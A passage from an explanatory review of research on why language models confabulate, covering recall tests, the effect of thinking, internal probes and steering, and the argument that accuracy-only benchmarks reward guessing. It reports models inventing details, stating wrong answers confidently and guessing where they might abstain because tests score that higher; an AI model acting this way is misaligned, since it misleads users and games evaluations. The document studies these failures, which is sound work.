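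The definitions account for part of the gap between encoding and recall, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) but all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A third of the facts would then look encoded but unrecalled, even though no question was harder than any other. Results for the same fact are surely related, so the real effect is smaller, but it shows up in GPT-5's scores. The model's recall rate is 83% in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but 65% when it has to pass all four questions.

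Reversed questions nevertheless seem to involve a failure of recall. The models could pick the right answer from a list, and thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on open reversed questions from nine percentage points to two.

### Does the source text give the answer away?

One WikiProfile fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The plain question mentions both bands and asks for the bassist's name. The encoding prompt also includes Love and Money's style, home city and founding year, and the other three founders' names and instruments. It stops mid-sentence at "along with bassist". The source texts average 116 words.

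Nobody could deduce the name Bobby Paterson from these details. A model that supplies it has almost certainly stored some link between him and the band, and the text served as a cue. Other facts are easier to guess. If the answer is a date or a place, for example, the surrounding text may leave only a few possibilities. Calderon and colleagues had a language model remove facts that were easy to guess from the text, and the smallest Gemma model could complete only 14% of the rest, so most passages don't make the answer obvious. But a stronger model may also be better at guessing. The researchers could measure this by giving models similar passages about events after their training, which they can't have stored.

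A cue can also prompt a model to recite a memorized passage. Wikipedia is probably prominent in the models' training data, so a model might complete a Wikipedia sentence from memory without being able to use the fact anywhere else. Calderon and colleagues accept this, because they deliberately define encoding as the ability to reproduce a fact in a setting like the one in which the model learned it. Their figure of 95% to 98% therefore describes what models can reproduce when prompted with familiar text. They caution that the result may not hold for sources other than Wikipedia.

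This may also explain some of the hidden knowledge that probes detect. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may state facts that seem visible only in its activations if it is given the right context. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same questions to see how often source text can also elicit the probe's top-ranked answer.

### Why thinking helps, and why more of it may not

Naming a bassist involves no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model do it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking switched on and off. They gave each model up to 100 attempts at each question and measured the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets of factual questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

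The extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with no thinking to 26.2% with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On the first set, gains grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. Filler of any length helped less than real thinking.

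The content of the thinking matters too. Models often list facts related to the question before they answer. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off, most of the benefit of thinking remained. The model had in effect written its own version of the source text in WikiProfile. These facts can also mislead the model, which was more likely to give a wrong final answer when its thinking included invented ones.

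Other experiments seem to contradict these findings. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models more time to think about factual questions and found no consistent gain in accuracy. Many of the models gave false answers more often. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort barely changed how many open questions their models got right.

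The main difference is that Calderon's team and *Thinking to Recall* compared thinking with no thinking, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking. Zhao's team acknowledges that switching thinking on can still help, and that the gains level off as thinking gets longer. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, used over eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting with almost no change in accuracy. In the experiment with filler text, the gains leveled off in a similar way.

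Longer thinking also changed how willing the models were to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b thought for longer about one set of questions, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, its thinking went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by invented details, and the answer was wrong. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it thought for longer, but 93% of the ones it avoided became refusals rather than right answers.

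Zhao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that further computation can't supply an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if the model contains no information about it, because such facts can't be worked out from anything else. The argument is sound, but it only limits a model to what it has stored, and GPT-5 seems to store far more than it recalls without thinking. Models may also be bad at retrieving what they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It finds that they don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

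Training may also determine whether thinking helps a model consistently. Calderon and colleagues used prompts alone to make the Gemma 3 models reason step by step. This made the models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right in nearly all eight. Models trained to think improved on both measures. Thinking may therefore have added variety to Gemma's answers more than it improved recall.

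### Rewording the question

Kim and colleagues look for stored knowledge by asking a question again in other ways, which they call re-elicitation. They tried 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five settings for how the model picks its words. If the model's original answer is wrong, the error gets one of three labels:

| Label | Right under any condition? | Expresses uncertainty under any condition? |
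|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes |
| Confabulation, in the paper's narrow sense | No | No |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

As reported earlier, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions when the instructions asked only for an answer. The labels "semantic illusion" and "narrow confabulation" help to predict which errors other methods can fix. Kim and colleagues tested published techniques for detecting and correcting hallucinations, none of which had access to the paraphrases. Techniques based on estimates of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the narrow confabulations. Techniques that gave the model outside information corrected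 about 20% of the narrow confabulations, which suggests that some of these errors come from missing knowledge.

The weakness of the test is that one right answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, and the chance of a lucky one grows with the number of attempts. Gemma's answers about the Volvo B58 show how much this matters. Gemma writes "Volvo" with a probability of 1.2%. If rewording the question didn't change that probability, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one right answer would be

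1 − (1 − 0.012)ⁿ

This is 11% for 10 attempts, 30% for 30, and over 99% for 450, which is the number of combinations of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings. The same error would probably count as a confabulation in a short test and as a semantic illusion in a long one. But the attempts aren't actually independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, and Kim and colleagues found that their labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

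They also checked that the paraphrases didn't contain hints. On average, the paraphrases made the right answer no more probable than the original question had. Most semantic illusions weren't the result of a single lucky reply. The median success rates of 17% and 13% mentioned earlier correspond to about five and four right answers in 30 paraphrases. Random guessing wouldn't produce that many right answers when the answer is a person's name, but it could if the model is choosing among a few likely countries or years. Half of the semantic illusions had success rates below these medians, so some may well be lucky guesses.

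Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Calderon's team compared how many facts a model got right with each wording. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with both wordings, this comparison shows no difference, even if the 60 questions are not the same. Kim's team followed individual questions, so it would count every one that changed from wrong to right.

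### How many errors are failures of recall?

The three tests give very different estimates of how often a model that fails has the answer stored.

| Evidence that the answer is stored | Models | Share of failures with such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe ranks it above all wrong answers | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | 14–41% |
| The model supplies it after reading the source text | Gemma 3 1B | 14% |
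| | Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| | GPT-5 | 88% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% |
| The model gives it after some rewording | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | 62% |

The range for the probe follows from the accuracy figures. The models answered 78.8% of the questions wrongly. When the reference answers were included, the probe's top-ranked answer was right on 32.0% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for the models' own answers. The questions that the models got wrong but the probe got right therefore make up between 10.8% and 32.0% of all questions. For WikiProfile, a failure is a fact that the model can't recall without thinking, and the share is the proportion of these facts that it has encoded.

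The estimates for Gemma 3 12B are fairly close, at 53% for completing the source text and 62% for rewording, although the second also includes Llama and the questions were different. So missing knowledge and failed recall both seem common in a small model. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, most failures on Wikipedia facts look like failed recall, even if the strict definition of knowing a fact inflates their number. The probe's figures are lower partly because its test is stricter, since the right answer often has to rank above hundreds of alternatives, and partly because the chosen facts are obscure.

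A stored answer explains how a model could have been right, but not why it gave a wrong answer instead of none. As described in the first section, Kim and colleagues found that inviting models to say "I don't know" nearly eliminated narrow confabulations but barely changed the share of semantic illusions. The models may still have expressed as much doubt about facts they had stored as about facts they couldn't reach. This wouldn't show up in the labels, because an error that the model corrects under any condition counts as a semantic illusion even if the model also said "I don't know". To find out, the researchers would have to report how often the models said "I don't know" on each type of question.

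## Does a model register that it does not know before it answers?

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, can examine what a model computes just before it writes a false answer. Questioning the model can't show this, because it only produces more replies. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model registers that it lacks a fact, its activations before the first word of the answer should differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

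Such a difference would only show a correlation. It might reflect how hard the question looks, or have no effect on the reply. To test for causation, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the reply changes. They call this steering, and Yang and Jia used it to make models retract their answers.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of ignorance in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

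The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation vector *x* into a few parts from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in this activation. The constant *b* is the same for every input. Training penalizes the number of active features as well as the reconstruction error, so nearly all the *a*'s are zero. The few active features often correspond to something a person can recognize.

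To find a feature for unknown names, the researchers scored every feature at the last token of each name:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To choose a feature for unknown names, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and kept the feature for which it was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way. In Gemma 2 2B, "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men* activated the "known" feature, while "Wilson Brown", *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" feature. Across ordinary text, the activity of these features had almost no correlation with the probability of the token, which suggests that they don't simply track how predictable the words are.

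The features were less reliable on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but a check that used only the "unknown" feature would miss nearly half of these songs in the Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

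These results are all correlations. To test for causation, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened features by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations, and asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and erasing its direction from the weights made the model decline far less often, so the feature affects whether the model answers. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced abstention slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce abstention.

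The changes needed were large, around twice the normal size of the activations, and the results could be erratic. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. It declined to answer when the steering strength α was 200, 300 or 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. In later layers, some attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) carry facts about a name to the end of the question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect across the later heads was significantly larger than that of a random feature in nine of ten comparisons, but in Gemma 2 9B it was larger in only one of ten. The second-best feature in the 9B model passed nine. If the mechanism is real, a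 model could fail to use a stored fact because it didn't recognize the name.

Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted these replies only slightly. An internal signal that separates known from unknown names may therefore have little influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge.

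### When a familiar name is enough

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million features and mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. They then tested the map by changing the features in the original model.

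One question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers gave the model a plain sentence to complete, without the format of a chat, it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. The map suggests the following steps:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
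3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the default suppressed, the features for Jordan and for sports can produce "Basketball".

The interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, so the account is incomplete.

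The same mechanism can allow a confabulation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

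The mechanism lets the model answer when it recognizes a name, whether or not it has the fact the question asks for. Familiarity is probably a good guide most of the time, because names that appear often in training text usually appear with facts about them. But a model can recognize Karpathy and associate him with deep learning without being able to name one of his papers. When asked for one, it is then likely to name a famous deep learning paper instead.

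A familiar name and a plausible association are enough to cause this misfire, whereas a lie would require the model to represent the attribution as false and have some reason to state it anyway. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model didn't know the answer. It may instead have stored one of Karpathy's papers and failed to recall it, but the gate would have misfired in that case too.

Fan and colleagues found that models confabulated more about obscure real works than about fictitious ones. The gate may also explain this result, since an obscure name may be just familiar enough to open it.

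It is unknown how many confabulations arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present cases where the method worked. They also changed the features by large amounts compared with the features' normal activity.

### A different default in small models

Declining isn't the default in every chat model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) asked three models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some concerned well-known facts, some obscure ones, and some events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all of them about the later events. It declined none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

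Qwen3-1.7B seems to decline questions that mention a recent date and to answer others whether or not it has the fact. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly.

Kazei also trained probes on the activations just before the first word of the reply. A probe can do well by using clues in the question, such as a date, so Kazei compared each one with classifiers that were given only the question's text and basic facts about it, including its subject and expected difficulty. The probes were better than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether a model would decline or answer wrongly, by 7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama the advantage was 2 points, which is within the noise. The probes' advantage in predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right was at most 3 points.

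Before it answers, then, Qwen's activations indicate whether it will decline, but little about whether it will be right beyond what can be predicted from the question alone. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that, just before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. If the feature's values for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off could catch about 67% of the wrong answers while wrongly flagging 33% of the right ones. Part of this score may also come from differences between the questions, because some, such as those about a city's elevation, are plainly harder than others, such as those about its country.

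For the causal test, Kazei pushed Qwen's activations along the direction that separated declining from answering wrongly, using 30 questions for each type of original reply. The push towards declining was 0.9 times the average size of the activations, and the push away from it was 1.2 times.

| Original reply | Pushed towards declining | Pushed away from declining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 97% began like a refusal, but only 30% declined | 10% declined |
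| Declined | 100% still declined | 77% gave a wrong answer |
| Right answer | 57% still right | 93% still right |

The push changed the first words of responses more than it changed whether the model abstained. Most responses that had been wrong now began with words like "As of 2024", but usually still gave an answer. When Kazei supplied such an opening without changing the activations, about one in three responses ended in abstention, roughly the same share as with the push. Pushing in the other direction mostly turned refusals into confabulations, which suggests that the model hadn't been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

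Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Pushes no larger than its normal activations made it decline 30% to 40% of the questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 3% to 20% for random pushes of the same size.

### The signal is strongest at the answer itself

Once a model begins to write, a probe can use the answer as well as the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families to predict whether an answer was right. They compared probes at different positions in the text, including the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives the probes' area under the curve for the two chat models.

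| Source of the score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, trivia | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The signal was fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the exact answer. The early signal could reflect the question's difficulty, but the rise at the answer must come from something else, because the question hasn't changed. The rise is much larger for mathematics than for trivia, perhaps because checking a result is easier than confirming a fact the model may not have stored.

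By this point the model has written the answer, so the strongest signal comes too late to prevent the error, though the model could still go back and correct it. The probes also show only a correlation, because a trained classifier may extract information from the activations that the model never uses.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and trained probes to identify different patterns of error from a single reply. The probes were good at recognizing questions that drew many different answers (area under the curve 0.84 to 0.90) but much worse at recognizing those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). A stable error seems to look much like other answers inside the model, which fits Yang and Jia's finding that models mostly represent their wrong answers as correct just after giving them.

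### Do correctness probes work on new tasks?

If models had one general signal for correctness, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic or film-review sentiment judgments. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on one dataset and testing them on others, using ten datasets in all. Most probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't seen, which at first suggests a general signal.

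However, the scoring favored the probes. An area below 0.5 means that a probe ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, and the researchers reversed the ranking in such cases, so 0.3 became 0.7. They did this to find signals that had merely reversed, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know to reverse its ranking. Even so, the transferred probes rarely beat a simpler check that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. Most exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another.

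How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. Kazei trained probes on one of three sets of factual questions and tested them on the others. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. Llama's activations were more informative to begin with. On PopQA, one of the three sets, its probe beat the classifiers based on the question by 25 percentage points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B.

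Size therefore doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had answered confidently but wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. That step could plausibly explain the difference, but testing this would require training the same model with and without it.

*HalluSAE* (2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders transfer better to new subjects than raw activations do, and that some correspond to particular errors, such as a changed number or a swapped name.

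### Errors about facts the model knows

A signal of ignorance can't catch an error about a fact the model knows. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors occur in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. They then asked about the known facts again in four other ways. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models on two sets of questions.

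| New prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be truthful | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Request in the voice of some persona | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Story in which Bob, a weak student, only has to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three wrong answers as examples | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The instruction may not have caused the change, because the new prompt also had one worked example instead of three.

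The story about Bob gives the model a reason to do badly, but it produced only 0.3 to 2.7 points more errors than the instruction to be truthful. Most of the errors in that setting therefore probably come from something other than playing a role, such as recall that fails when the wording changes. Wrong examples added 4 to 15 points, which suggests that models tend to continue a pattern of false answers.

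Another instruction to be factual, this time "regardless of any issues in the text", corrected 9% to 51% of the errors about known facts but only 1% to 3% of the other errors. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The model had already answered the questions about known facts correctly six times out of six, so almost any new prompt might restore some of the right answers.

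In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) changed the model's activations instead of the prompt. For 48 attention heads, they subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the heads' activations. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known facts and 5% to 7% of other errors. Since the method supplies no facts, the gap in correction rates is causal evidence that the two groups of errors differ in what the model has stored.

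Steering also corrected some errors in the second group. If the model lacked those facts, steering should have corrected almost none of these errors except by luck. The group probably includes some failures of recall, since six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact, as the experiments with source text and with the ranking of candidate answers showed.

Low confidence can warn of some errors, but not all, when a model knows the fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from errors about known facts. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain, so a system that withheld only uncertain answers would miss them.

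Assistant training made the problem worse. About 20% of such errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model, and about 20% had one of at least 0.9 in the chat version. Certainty on errors was about the same in the larger Gemma 2 27B as in the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly higher.

These confident errors tend to recur on the same questions, even though the model answers those questions correctly under some other prompt. When the researchers compared two prompts, the confident errors overlapped much more than randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. For the Mistral chat model on trivia, 36% of the confident errors made under either prompt occurred under both, compared with 8% for the random sets.

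## Does training reward guessing over saying "I don't know"?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The changing dates suggest that the model had not stored the date or couldn't retrieve it, but that doesn't explain why it guessed instead of saying it didn't know.

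Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces a model that states facts it never learned. The later training that turns it into an assistant could remove this habit, they say, but the habit persists because developers judge their models mainly by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

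### From judging statements to generating them

The argument about pretraining starts with a yes-or-no question: is this statement a valid output? Kalai and colleagues imagine a set of plausible statements, some valid (*V*) and some false (*E*). A test of judgment then mixes equal parts of valid statements from the training text and false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The researchers count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1 ÷ |*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

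generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model's output is false, and judging error is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. The two corrections are usually small. For a birthday, |*V*| is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and |*E*| is 364, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

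A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*| and will sometimes generate it. It can also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, all the statements it rejects, valid and false, have about 10% of its probability in total. The valid ones can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 10% goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

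The bound means that a model can't generate reliably if its probabilities don't separate valid statements from false ones. It doesn't guarantee that a model with good judgment will generate true statements. The proof also classifies a statement as valid only if the model's probability of writing it is above a cut-off. Asking the model whether the statement is true may be more accurate, as it was for the models that Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts.

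### Birthdays that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that no rule can predict. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) made an earlier version of the argument, using the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting text well, but a model that generates whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones, because few of the possible combinations of people, meals and places ever occurred.

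The estimate of how often this happens uses Alan Turing's method for predicting how much of a future sample will be new. Suppose a training text states birthdays 1,000 times. Fifty famous people account for 800 of these statements, and the other 200 are about 200 different people, each mentioned once. The share of statements about people who appear only once, called the singleton rate, is 20%. Turing's method estimates that roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people who haven't appeared yet.

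A model has no information about the birthdays of people its training text never mentioned, so it will guess the right date about once in 365 attempts. If it states birthdays for these people as often as the source does, about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. An ideal learner would remember the birthdays of the 200 people it saw once, and their number is used only to estimate how many others are missing. Real models probably make more errors than this, since Davidson and colleagues found that a model needs to see a fact repeatedly before it can state it.

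Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". For birthdays, with probability of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ 364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the middle terms subtract about half a point each, which leaves a minimum of about 19% before δ. With a million examples, the term containing *N* is almost 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model can keep its errors close to the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound can't be much higher.

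These proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as the text. Real training data contains falsehoods, and users may ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, so actual error rates could be higher. The proofs also assume that the right answers follow no pattern. A model that can narrow down an answer, for example by guessing a person's nationality from their name, could make fewer errors.

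### Why a model trained to predict text doesn't abstain

Pretraining can lead a model to guess without rewarding it for deceiving anyone. It minimizes prediction loss, which is lowest when the model gives each statement the same probability it has in the training text. If text about a person usually includes a date and rarely describes the date as unknown, a model that matches the text will give a date too.

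The loss also explains why δ should be small after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn to do so. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that reinforcement learning weakened the match.

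Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that confabulation is inevitable. A program could answer some questions using a database of answers and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to the rest, and never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated in the sense used in the proof, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in ordinary text. Abstaining therefore conflicts with imitating text, so a model has to learn to abstain in later training.

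The singleton argument doesn't cover every confabulation. Kalai and Vempala point out that even uncited papers tend to appear on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so a model doesn't have to invent references for statistical reasons. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The titles that GPT-4 invented for Agrawal and colleagues therefore need another explanation, such as failed recall or the wording of the request. The argument also doesn't cover GPT-4's false factors of 10733, because arithmetic follows rules.

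The more general bound does apply to such errors when a model can't represent the rule. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it reads the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. This kind of error calls for a better method, because abstaining would give up an answer that the model could have worked out.

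### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues compare later training to preparing for an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

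Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. On a test that counts only right answers, the guesser scores 64 and the abstainer 60, so the guesser ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. A separate hallucination test would reveal the difference, but the guesser would still lead on every test that counts only right answers.

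Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Four of the ten use a language model as a grader, which may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

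The researchers propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a confidence target *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The expected value of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should therefore abstain, because answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. With ordinary accuracy scoring, the same guess is worth +0.6.

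| Scoring | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| Target of 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Target of 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Target of 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The SAT, a US college admission test, used to penalize wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams still do or did until recently. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its confidence target, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this system. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious model or one that guesses more does best, so developers have little reason to agree on a ranking. If it is stated, a single model can adjust to each target and do well on all of them.

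Testers could then check whether a model answers more selectively as the target rises. But a model might learn to respond to the sentence about penalties without becoming more careful in general. Chatbot users rarely state a target, so a fair test would also include questions without one.

### Models that abstain more often

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

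| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini would rank higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It would outscore o4-mini under any system that deducted more than about 0.04 points for a wrong answer. But it guessed too often for a confidence target of 0.5, which deducts one point for a wrong answer. For every 100 questions, it would score −4 and o4-mini −51, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

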